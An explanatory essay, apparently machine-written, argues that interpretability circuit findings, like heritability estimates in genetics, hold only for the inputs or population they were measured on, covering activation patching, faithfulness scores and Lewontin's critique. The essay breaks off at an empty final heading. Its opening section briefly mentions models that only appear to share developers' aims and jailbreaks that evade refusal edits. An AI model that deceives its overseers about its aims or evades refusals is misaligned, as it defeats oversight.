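# Why interpretability findings are relative to the input distribution they were measured on

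## Circuits, attribution scores and the inputs they are measured on

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. One of its main products is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers look for a circuit on a chosen set of prompts, then check on further prompts of the same kind that the circuit alone behaves much as the full network does. The score from that check measures how well the two match on those prompts, but people who want to use the circuit are often interested in other prompts.

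Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave the language model Qwen2.5-7B lists of objects in boxes and asked what a certain box contained. Using only prompts that asked about the first object in the list, they found a circuit that scored 0.93 on new prompts of that type, on a scale where 1 means a match with the full model. The same circuit scored 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth object, even though both types of prompt would ordinarily be described as the same task.

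A measurement's input distribution is the set of inputs it was made on, together with how often each kind occurs. Kinds of input that were absent from it or very rare in it are out of distribution. Questions about the eighth object, for example, were out of distribution for a circuit found on questions about the first.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that safety researchers look inside models partly because training and testing on behaviour alone can miss failures, such as a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an internal edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests in testing does not justify any claim about new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around refusals).

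### Components, ablation and patching

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Most current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and its components read from this stream and add their outputs back to it. The two main kinds of component are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier position and copies some of the information there to the current position. An MLP layer works on each position separately.

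GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with one MLP and 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 heads. Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so that output can be part of the input to any later component. Each link from an earlier component to a later one is called an edge. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and aim for circuits that keep 1 or 2% of them.

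To find out whether a component matters, researchers ablate it: they replace its output with an uninformative value and see what changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's mean output over some dataset, or its output on another input, and the choice affects the result. Activation patching is the version that uses another input, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a question of fact. It takes three runs of the model:

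1. In the clean run, the model gets "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
2. In the counterfactual run, it gets an altered prompt, "The Louvre is in", and favours "Paris". The researcher saves the value of every component's output.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the Louvre run.

If "Rome" now becomes less likely relative to "Paris", the component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Researchers usually measure this change with the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". This measure is useful because components that raise both logits equally don't affect it.

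The counterfactual input determines which components patching can detect. If both prompts are in English and have a place as the answer, a component that responds only to those features gives the same output in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. If the counterfactual were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would pick out components that handle language instead.

The direction of patching also matters. Putting counterfactual values into the clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean values into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient. In real models, two heads sometimes feed a third, and either alone is sufficient. Knocking out one then has no effect because the other still works, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time in the clean run will conclude that neither matters.

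### From averaged scores to a circuit

An attribution score measures how much a component or an edge contributes to a behaviour. In the standard procedure, as Rai and colleagues describe it, a researcher computes a score s(e; x) for every edge e on every prompt x in a dataset, averages each edge's scores over the prompts, and ranks the edges by their averages. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour, with 80% a common target. The averages depend on which prompts the researcher collected and in what proportions, and the procedure returns one circuit even if the model handles different prompts in different ways.

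Patching tens of thousands of edges one by one is slow, so many studies estimate the scores instead. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in an edge's activation (counterfactual value minus clean value) by the slope of the loss with respect to the input of the receiving component. This gives a linear estimate of the patch's effect, which fails when the slope is flat at the clean input but a larger change would affect the loss. Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between the counterfactual and the clean input.

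Then comes the test of the circuit as a whole. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on given inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the measure of behaviour, normally the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the counterfactual prompt, averaged over the test prompts. G is the full model and C is the circuit, so m(C) is the measure when everything outside the circuit takes its value from the counterfactual prompt. ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated.

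Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit, which gives the counterfactual answer, has a logit difference of −4. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.2 then scores 7.2/8, or 0.9. A circuit with a logit difference of zero still scores 0.5, even though it gives the two answers equal logits.

f can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which happens if the ablation removed components that suppressed that answer. It falls below 0 when the circuit does worse than no circuit. Rai and colleagues report that a circuit found on addition problems in a Llama model scored −0.17 on the questions about boxes.

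Whether 1.2 is a good score depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding components that help performance and for finding all components that affect it, for better or worse. For the second aim, 1.2 is as far from the ideal of 1 as 0.8 is. *MIB* therefore computes f at many circuit sizes and reports both the area under the resulting curve and the area between the curve and 1. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) adopted the same two measures to compare methods.

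### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". John, the subject, occurs twice, and Mary, the indirect object, occurs once.

Wang and colleagues made their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects, using both orders of the two names. Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For ablation, they replaced outputs with their means on the same templates filled with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information the task depends on, that a name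 has occurred before.

According to "Interpretability in the Wild", GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence in three steps: it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The paper attributes this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the subject's second occurrence, attend to its first occurrence and write down that position |
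| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the subject's first occurrence to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, pick up the signal of repetition and steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
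| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower the logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the Name Movers are ablated |

With all other attention heads ablated, these 26 gave a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. (This is the ratio m(C)/m(G), which agrees with the formula above when the empty circuit scores zero.) The MLPs stayed intact throughout, and the model's performance depends on them, since ablating all those after the first layer made the logit difference negative.

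Wang and colleagues also applied a harder test, completeness, which made the 87% look less conclusive. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect their performance equally. The effects were roughly equal when the heads were chosen at random. But when the researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal produced the largest gap between circuit and model, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the whole of the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without the Negative and Backup heads was about as faithful as the full circuit, so the faithfulness score did not show which was more complete.

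This 2022 result is about a small model, and researchers continue to test it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the 87% figure varies considerably with the details of the ablation. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured a faithfulness of 0.895 on the original type of prompt and 1.285 when both names occurred twice. IOI is one of the four tasks in *MIB*, and researchers were still using it as a test case in November 2026.

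### Importance claims and mechanism claims

The account of the IOI circuit contains two kinds of claim. An importance claim is about how much a component matters on average over some inputs, for example how much patching a head lowers the logit difference. A mechanism claim is about what a component computes from what it receives, for example that a head attends to a name and copies it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw nearly the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role, and note that one intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does.

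Ablating a head can have little effect even when other evidence supports a claim about what it does. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the Backup heads took over. By that measure the Name Movers hardly matter, but the result doesn't undermine the claim that they copy names, which rests on a different test. The researchers took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through the weights a head uses to write its output, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for the Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

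Patching in outputs from specially altered prompts separated two signals carried by the S-Inhibition heads: where the repeated name first occurred, and which name it was. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T. P is 1 for a correct position signal and −1 for an inverted one. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one of the prompt's two names. The formula predicts what the model will do under each combination of signals, which is more informative than finding that the heads are important.

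Most circuit studies report attribution scores and faithfulness, which support claims about importance. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the evaluation prompts, but doesn't establish that the behaviour is located only there. Nor does a high score show that there is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed prompts from two tasks that a model handles differently and got one circuit that was faithful on both. A model's good performance on a task shows even less about its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six solved IOI with at least 98.9% accuracy. Three heads carried the answer in GPT-2 small and two did in each of the other models, in the sense that swapping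 in those heads' activations from another prompt reliably redirected the output.

Circuit research usually has two phases, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). Researchers first find the parts responsible for a behaviour, then explain what each part does. The main reported score comes from the first phase, but readers can easily mistake it for support for the explanation.

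Claims about mechanisms are better candidates for use on new prompts than measurements of average effects. An average effect can change merely because the mix of prompts changed. A head that copies names, for example, may have no effect on a dataset without names, even though its mechanism is the same. Researchers still have to check the mechanism on inputs, too. Wang and colleagues did some of this outside their templates. They confirmed on random sequences of tokens that two of the Duplicate Token heads attend to earlier copies of a token, but they skipped some further checks for lack of time. They also found a second use for Induction heads, which earlier work had described as continuing repeated sequences. In IOI, the output of these heads serves as a pointer to a position, which researchers would not have learned from the prompts on which they first described the heads.

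## Why heritability holds only for the population measured

An average effect that changes with the mix of cases is an old problem in genetics, where the best-known example is heritability. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance in a population that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = V_G / V_P

V_P is the variance of the trait, the average squared distance between an individual's value and the population mean. V_G is the part of V_P associated with differences in genotype, an individual's genetic makeup. The ratio V_G/V_P ranges from 0 to 1. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) cites an estimate of around 0.7 for height in the white British population.

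This ratio is broad-sense heritability. Breeders use a narrower version that counts only the genetic variance from gene effects that add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Heritability* explains that this version equals R/S, where S is how far the chosen parents are from the population mean and R is how far their offspring are from it. If this heritability is 0.4 and a farmer breeds from plants 10 cm taller than average, the next generation should be about 4 cm taller than that average.

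Researchers often estimate heritability in people by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins share their upbringing to the same degree, heritability can be estimated by doubling the difference between the identical twins' correlation in a trait and the fraternal twins' correlation. For example, if the correlation in height is 0.95 for identical twins and 0.55 for fraternal twins, the estimate is 2 × 0.40, or 0.8.

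*From observational to dynamic genetics* points out that heritability describes differences between people, so a heritability of 0.8 for height doesn't mean that 80% of one person's height comes from genes. Genes can also be important to a trait that has low heritability. *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence* gives the example of the number of fingers on a hand. Human genes build a hand with five fingers, but much of the variation in that number comes from accidents with power tools and machines.

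### Lewontin's linear model

In 1969 the educational psychologist Arthur Jensen argued from the high heritability of IQ among white people that the difference in average IQ between white and black Americans was largely genetic. *Diversity and its causes* (Shen and Feldman, 2022) recounts the geneticist Richard Lewontin's first objection, from 1970, which used two imaginary cases from plant biology. In the first, two populations are so inbred that neither has any genetic variation, but they differ genetically from each other. Heritability is zero within each population, even though the difference between their averages is entirely genetic. In the second, all the variation within each population is genetic, but the difference between their averages is entirely environmental. Heritability within groups therefore doesn't show why the groups differ.

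Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) makes a more general argument about dividing variance among causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the paper as an informal account of what population geneticists already knew, with precursors in the work of Lancelot Hogben and R. A. Fisher.

Lewontin starts with the case of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each contributed. Genes and environment are like the second pair, so geneticists ask a different question: how much of an individual's *deviation from the average* goes with each cause? The usual answer is a linear model:

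Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

- Y is the individual's trait value, and m is the mean of the whole population.
- G is the mean of all individuals with the same genotype, so G − m is the deviation that goes with the genotype.
- E is the mean of all individuals in the same environment, and E − m is the deviation that goes with that environment.
- GE is the interaction. It is the part of the average deviation for this genotype in this environment that the previous two terms don't cover.
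- e is everything else, such as measurement error and random events in development.

Squaring each term and averaging over the population gives its variance. These variances add up to V_P as long as genotype and environment are independent, meaning that each genotype is as common in one environment as in any other.

Lewontin calls the equation a tautology, because GE and e absorb whatever the other terms miss. All of its terms are also measured in units of the trait, not of temperature or DNA. A small environmental variance can therefore mean that environments barely differ, or that they differ a lot and the organisms are insensitive to them. A small genetic variance can mean that no version of the genes would affect the trait much, or that the genes matter a lot but everybody has the same version.

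G and E are also averages over one particular population. G is a genotype's average over the environments its carriers live in, and E is an environment's average over the genotypes found there. Lewontin calls the analysis of variance "local" because its results depend on which genotypes and environments a population has, and in what proportions.

### An example with two genotypes

Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction instead, which is the full table of which trait value a genotype produces in each environment. Here are norms of reaction for two imaginary genotypes:

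| | Cold | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Genotype 2 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose the genotypes are equally common, a share p of each lives in the heat, and there is no random error. Genotype 1 then has a mean of 12 and genotype 2 has a mean of 8 + 8p, for a population mean of 10 + 4p. The genotype means lie on opposite sides of the population mean, each at a distance of 2 − 4p (a negative value means they have swapped sides), so

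V_G = (2 − 4p)² = 4(1 − 2p)²

Averaged over the genotypes, the trait value is 10 in the cold and 14 in the heat. For two values that differ by 4 and occur with shares 1 − p and p, the variance is

V_E = 4² × p(1 − p) = 16p(1 − p)

Finally, the interaction term has a size of 4p for everyone in the cold and 4(1 − p) for everyone in the heat. Its variance is

V_GE = (1 − p)(4p)² + p(4(1 − p))² = 16p(1 − p)

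| Share of hot environments | V_G | V_E | V_GE | Heritability | Mean of genotype 1 minus mean of genotype 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.84 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 3.92 |
| 10% | 2.56 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.47 | 3.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 0.47 | −3.20 |

Heritability falls from 0.92 to 0 even though both genotypes develop by the same rules throughout. Heritability is also the same at 10% and 90%, although genotype 1 has the higher average in one population and genotype 2 in the other.

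The terms for a single individual also change with the share of hot environments, even though the individual, its genes and its own surroundings stay the same. For a carrier of genotype 2 who lives in the heat and has a trait value of 16, the genotype term is −1.6 if 10% of environments are hot and +1.6 if 90% are.

Some definitions of broad-sense heritability, such as the one in *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024), include the interaction in the genetic variance. Under that definition, heritability is 0.5 instead of 0 when 50% of environments are hot, and 0.96 when 1% are hot, so it still depends on the climate.

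### The argument in steps

Lewontin's argument has five steps:

1. Heritability is a ratio of variances, and a variance is an average over the individuals in a population.
2. V_G comes from the genotypes' means, and each of those is an average over the environments in which the genotype's carriers live.
3. If the difference between genotypes varies from one environment to another, the differences between their means depend on how common each environment is.
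4. The mix of environments and genotypes can change while the norms of reaction stay the same.
5. So one set of norms can produce many heritabilities, and heritability alone is not enough to predict the trait under a different mix.

The first two steps follow from the definitions. The third is arithmetic, but it depends on a condition that has to be tested by experiment for each trait. The fourth is true of human environments, which can change within a generation.

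Different norms can also produce the same heritability. The norms above give 0.5 when about 9% of environments are hot. Suppose instead that genotype 1 has values of 8 in the cold and 12 in the heat, and genotype 2 has values of 12 and 16. These norms also give 0.5 when half of environments are hot. So you can't tell from heritability alone whether the better genotype depends on the climate.

The argument shows that heritability can change a lot between populations, but not that it usually does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many evolutionary biologists assume that interactions are generally small, while Lewontin held that they are not negligible. Some philosophers have since defended causal interpretations of heritability.

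### When the effects simply add

The second pair of norms (8 and 12 for genotype 1, 12 and 16 for genotype 2) has no interaction. Genotype 2 is ahead by 4 in both climates, and heat adds 4 to both genotypes. Geneticists call such effects additive. V_G is now 4 whatever the climate, but V_E is still 16p(1 − p), so the heritability still changes:

| Share of hot environments | Heritability with interaction | Heritability with additive effects | Lead of genotype 2 with additive effects |
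|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.96 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.74 | 4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 4 |

This comparison separates two kinds of dependence that people often merge. Heritability is a ratio that depends on how much each cause varies, even when the effects simply add. More varied environments increase V_P, so the genetic share falls. The effects themselves depend on the mix only when the causes interact. In the additive case, a researcher who measured the genotypes' difference of 4 in one climate could correctly expect the same difference in the other, but not the same heritability.

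Measurement error, for example, changes the ratio by increasing V_P, without changing the effect of any gene. *Which mouse multiparental population is right for your study?* (2023) warns that error in measuring a trait will probably reduce estimates of its heritability.

Lewontin recognised one exception to his argument. When effects add, he wrote, the circumstances that shape the distributions of genotypes and environments are irrelevant. They are irrelevant to the effects, which is what he meant by functional relationships, but they still influence the share of variance.

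Lewontin also thought that researchers assumed additivity too readily. One defence of the assumption is that it is the simplest hypothesis, which he dismissed as a prejudice. Another is that an additive model is a good first approximation, as a straight line is to a curve. A straight line fits a curve well only near one point, so even if this defence is right, the result is local.

Researchers may find little interaction between genotype and environment even when the effect is large in some environments, because a population that rarely meets an environment provides little evidence about what happens there. In the example with crossing genotypes, when only 1% of environments are hot, the interaction accounts for less than 4% of the total variance. An additive model then seems to fit well, even though the order of the genotypes is reversed in the heat.

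Human lifespan is a real case in which both the ratio and the effects seem to change. *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%* (Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues, 2026) examines how heritability is affected by extrinsic deaths, those from outside causes such as accidents and infections. Among Danish twins born between 1870 and 1900, the heritability of lifespan was 0.23. Removing extrinsic deaths from two mathematical models fitted to these twins raised it to 0.57 in one and 0.47 in the other.

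Their simulations divided identical twins into three genetic groups that age at different rates. The correlation between twins' lifespans was 0.37 without extrinsic deaths, but 0.13 with them at historical levels. Extrinsic deaths increased the spread of lifespans within each group, which lowers the genetic share of the variation. They also reduced the effect of the genes by moving the groups' averages closer together, because a genotype that slows ageing makes little difference to someone who dies of an infection at 30.

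The size of the correction is disputed. *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability* (2026) argues that susceptibility to outside causes of death can run in families, and that leaving this out inflates the modelled heritability by about 9 percentage points. But Shenhar and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on their correction. Between the earliest and latest births in a group of Swedish twins born from 1900 to 1935, extrinsic mortality fell by a factor of three and the uncorrected heritability roughly doubled. The sample was only about 1,000 pairs, and other conditions also changed over those years, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

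Social norms may have similar effects. According to *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, researchers think the heritability of fertility in the United States rose substantially in the mid-twentieth century because more choices about having children became acceptable, which allowed genetic differences to affect fertility more. They think rigid norms and the one-child policy lowered it in China.

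### Four determinants, and why a larger sample doesn't help

Lewontin lists four things that jointly determine the size of a variance component:

1. the norms of reaction;
2. how common each genotype is;
3. which environments the population lives in, and how common each is;
4. any tendency of particular genotypes to end up in particular environments.

Only the first describes how genes and environments produce the trait. The second affects estimates of environmental variance as well as genetic variance. If nearly everyone in the example had genotype 1, whose trait value is always 12, V_E would be close to zero in any climate. If nearly everyone had genotype 2, V_E would be large. Lewontin therefore calls the apparent separation of causes an illusion, because the genetic variance depends on the environments and the environmental variance depends on the genotypes.

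The fourth determinant is gene-environment covariance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of plants whose genes make them grow large and also spread their roots or seeds into richer soil. This covariance increases the variance in height, and some of the increase comes from the soil. Similarly, tall and athletic children may get more basketball training, and identical twins may both get it even if they grow up apart. It would be wrong to credit their genes for all the resulting skill.

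Other people's behaviour can create the same pattern. Lewontin describes a causal chain in which genes affect skin colour, skin colour leads to discrimination in hiring, and discrimination lowers income. The linear model would count this as heritability of economic success. When genotype and environment covary perfectly, the variance cannot be divided between them. If everybody with genotype 1 lived in the cold and everybody with genotype 2 in the heat, no amount of data from that population could separate the effects of genotype and temperature.

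Lewontin argued that more data from the same population would not solve this problem. A larger random sample brings an estimate closer to the true value for the population sampled, but a heritability of 0.47 is already the true value for the two genotypes when 10% of environments are hot. Measuring a million individuals there would give that figure very precisely, and it would still be wrong for a population in which half of environments are hot. A researcher who wants to know about the second population needs data from hot environments, or the norms of reaction.

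### What happens when somebody changes a cause

Giving everyone the same genotype can reduce the total variance by more than the genetic variance, V_G, or even increase it, although V_G is often mistaken for the amount of variation that would disappear. In the example of the crossing genotypes with half of environments hot, the total variance is 8 and V_G is 0. If everyone had genotype 1, all trait values would be 12 and the variance would fall to 0. If everyone had genotype 2, half would have a value of 8 and half 16, and the variance would double to 16.

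The same can happen with environments. Lewontin describes two genotypes whose norms of reaction cross near the population's usual temperature, so they differ little in most of the conditions they meet. Keeping everyone at one temperature far from the crossing point would remove all environmental variation, but it would also expose a large difference between the genotypes, and the total variance could rise. The common reading would be correct if the effects of genotype and environment were additive. When they interact, predicting the variance requires knowing the norms of reaction, the current mix of genotypes and environments, and which genotype or environment everyone will have.

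Intervention can work even when a trait is highly heritable. Lewontin's example is the inborn errors of metabolism, diseases in which a genetic fault disrupts the body's chemistry. In phenylketonuria, for instance, the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein, and the build-up damages the brain. If everyone eats an ordinary diet, the difference between those who have the disease and those who don't is genetic, so its heritability can be close to 1. Yet a diet low in phenylalanine, begun soon after birth, prevents most of the damage. Before anyone tried the diet, it contributed nothing to the variance, so an analysis of variance could not have shown that it would work.

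A trait is canalised when it stays nearly the same over a range of genotypes and environments but becomes sensitive to both outside that range. Lewontin notes that this range corresponds to the environments that have historically been most common for the species. Measuring the trait there would make genes and environment both appear to have little effect, even though the variance could grow sharply in new conditions.

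Only measurement can show how often real norms of reaction cross, and when Lewontin wrote there was little evidence. He drew on data that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published in 1944 about the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. They had taken copies of one chromosome from a wild population, bred flies with two identical copies of each, and recorded how well the larvae survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5°C. A few genotypes survived poorly at every temperature, probably because of a single harmful gene. Most responded to temperature, but by different amounts, so many of their curves crossed and a ranking of the genotypes at one temperature was often wrong at another.

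Shen and Feldman report that in later experiments by Lewontin and his student Anand Gupta, temperature affected the number of bristles on the flies, and its effect differed from strain to strain. Together with older work on plants, this is good evidence that interactions occur in nature, but a few traits in a few species can't establish how large they usually are. Lewontin considered norms of reaction impossible to measure for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a series of environments.

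## How well genetic findings carry over to other populations

Lewontin showed that heritability can change when a population's genotypes or environments change. He didn't show how much it usually changes, which anyone applying an estimate to a new population also needs to know. Researchers use the term "transport" for carrying a causal finding from the population where they measured it to another.

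Some philosophers think people have concluded too much from Lewontin's argument. Sesardić (2005), in *Making sense of heritability*, defended the view that researchers can usefully measure the separate contributions of heredity and environment to psychological differences. Egeland (2023), in *Heritability and Etiology*, draws on that book and gives five replies to Lewontin:

1. How far a heritability estimate generalises is an empirical question, which nobody can settle by analysing the concept.
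2. Some estimates do recur. For example, researchers have found high heritability for general intelligence in countries on different continents.
3. An association that holds in only one population can still be causal there.
4. Lewontin asks for knowledge of causes under every condition, a standard that would rule out most causal claims in science.
5. People can know that something is a cause without knowing its mechanism.

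### Whether heritability recurs

Whether a heritability estimate generalises to another population is an empirical question. This is consistent with Lewontin's argument, which allows for two populations turning out alike. But it counts against the many authors, listed by Egeland, who went further and inferred that an estimate can't apply to any other population. If two populations have the same norms of reaction and similar mixes of genotypes and environments, their heritabilities will be similar too.

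Twin studies give some evidence that heritability estimates are similar across populations. *Genetic and environmental variation in educational attainment* pooled 193,518 twins from 16 countries and found a heritability of 0.43, with no difference between Europe, North America and Australia, and East Asia. Heritability was higher, though, for people born before 1950 (0.44) than for those born later (0.38).

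Regional averages can also hide differences within a region. *Nature, Nurture, and the Meaning of Educational Attainment* cites a twin study in which the heritability of education was 45% for women and 48% for men in Finland, but 18% and 38% in Minnesota. The article attributes the low figure for Minnesotan women to the environment that twins share, which accounted for 50% of the variation among women and 25% among men. These percentages alone can't prove that explanation, because they are shares of a total, so a larger share for one cause always means a smaller share for the others.

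Height is a better case for Egeland. *Genetic and environmental influences on adult human height across birth cohorts* covered 143,390 pairs of twins born between 1886 and 1994. Its heritability estimates ranged from 0.69 to 0.84 for men and from 0.53 to 0.78 for women, with no clear trend over time. This went against the plausible hypothesis that heritability rises as living standards improve. But genetic variance generally increased over the period, so the rest of the variance must have grown roughly in proportion.

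A ratio can therefore stay the same while the quantities used to calculate it change, as happened with the crossing genotypes. Similar estimates from two countries are good evidence that the next estimate from a similar country will be close to them, but much weaker evidence that the genes have the same effects in both.

### What an estimate can show about causes

Egeland's other three replies are about causation. He argues that causal relations typically have three properties: the cause and effect are associated, manipulating the cause changes the effect, and the effect would have been different if the cause had been different. He holds that a heritability above zero indicates all three, and so makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the differences in the trait.

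Manipulation is the weak step, because neither twin studies nor genome-wide studies change anyone's genes. Egeland infers manipulability from the equation V_P = V_G + V_E, in which changing V_G alone must change V_P. But the equation leaves out interaction and covariance, which he assumes are not large. In the crossing-genotypes example, giving everyone genotype 1 could remove all the variance even when V_G was 0. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* similarly concludes that heritability in the standard model reflects how eliminating genetic differences would change the variance, but that the analysis of variance misestimates this effect when there is interaction or covariance.

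Egeland is right that a relationship can be causal in one place and absent in another. This limits what Lewontin's argument can establish about causation, but it gives no reason to expect a finding from one population to hold in another.

Egeland's complaint about Lewontin's standard is also partly right. Lewontin contrasted the local analysis of variance with a "global analysis of causes". Egeland objects that we know sugar consumption causes diabetes without having studied it in every possible environment, and that medicine and psychology mostly need to know what happens under fairly normal conditions. This is a good defence of using a finding under the conditions in which researchers established it. But it doesn't help with an untried treatment, such as the diet for phenylketonuria before its introduction, because the treatment creates a condition outside the normal range.

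Egeland points out that we know a third copy of chromosome 21 lowers IQ, even though we know little about how. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, sides with Lewontin and stresses that researchers know almost nothing about how genetic differences produce differences in behaviour. Both can be right, because knowing that a cause operates takes different evidence from knowing where it will stop operating. Egeland says, for example, that we know smoking causes cancer partly because studies found the association in different populations living under varied conditions. Without a mechanism, researchers needed evidence from many populations, which a single heritability estimate doesn't provide.

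Egeland accepts that interaction and covariance are the most important objections, and that whether an estimate supports a causal conclusion must be judged case by case. He also reports that researchers have replicated very few interactions between genes and environment in humans, and that these are usually small. This is evidence against large interactions in common environments, but it is weak evidence about rare environments. Part of the dispute may also be about words. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) traces the disagreement between Lewontin and Sesardić to different concepts of genetic causation.

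### Contrasts and background conditions

The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined when responsibility for an outcome can be divided among its causes. It can be divided between Lewontin's two bricklayers, but according to Egeland, Sober is one of many who think it makes no sense to divide one person's weight between genes and environment. Sober has also argued that covariance between genes and environment threatens a causal reading of heritability.

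Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, thinks we can divide responsibility even for one individual, provided we say what we are comparing it with. (ANOVA is the analysis of variance.) He defines the strength of a cause as

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a chosen alternative, and W is the background conditions, which stay fixed. Northcott illustrates this with imaginary plant heights:

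| | Expensive fertiliser | Average fertiliser | Cheap fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified breed | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| Normal breed | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Old breed | 75 | 45 | 15 |

For the plant of height 85, expensive fertiliser has a strength of 30 compared with average fertiliser, and the modified breed has a strength of 5 compared with the normal one. If the alternatives were no genes and no environment, there would be no plant, so each cause would have a strength of 85. Northcott suspects that people have these alternatives in mind when they call the question senseless.

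If all nine combinations are equally common, the analysis of variance gives a sum of squares of 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for breed, but breed can still be the better purchase. Suppose a farmer can afford either to switch entirely to the modified breed or to raise the share of plants on expensive fertiliser from a third to 40%, with the rest split equally between the other two. Switching breed adds 5 to the average height, while the extra fertiliser adds 3. If the farmer could instead afford to put half the plants on expensive fertiliser, the gain would be 7.5, and fertiliser would be the better choice. The variances are the same in both cases, so the farmer can't use them to decide which to buy.

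Northcott's measure is better suited to decisions, but it is also local because it depends on W. The norms of reaction that Lewontin preferred depend on W too. For example, a table of how genotypes respond to temperature may no longer be accurate if the oxygen level changes.

Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, distinguishes several reasons why an estimate might fail to carry over. One is that the causes have different frequencies. He imagines four genotypes, of which only the fourth raises the risk of skin cancer. The heritability of skin cancer is zero in a population that has only the first three genotypes and positive in one that has the last three, although each genotype has the same effect in both. Another reason is low invariance, meaning that the relationship between cause and effect holds for only some values of the cause, such as a narrow range of sun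 exposure. A third is low stability, meaning that the relationship changes with background conditions, for example if a diet rich in antioxidants made people more tolerant of the sun.

Bourrat argues that these problems affect every science of complex systems, including psychology, where one large project replicated fewer than 40% of results. He concludes that researchers should keep interpreting such findings causally, but also describe the population and test how far the relationship holds. This seems the most useful response to Lewontin because it turns an objection in principle into several things researchers can check.

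### Polygenic scores as a direct test

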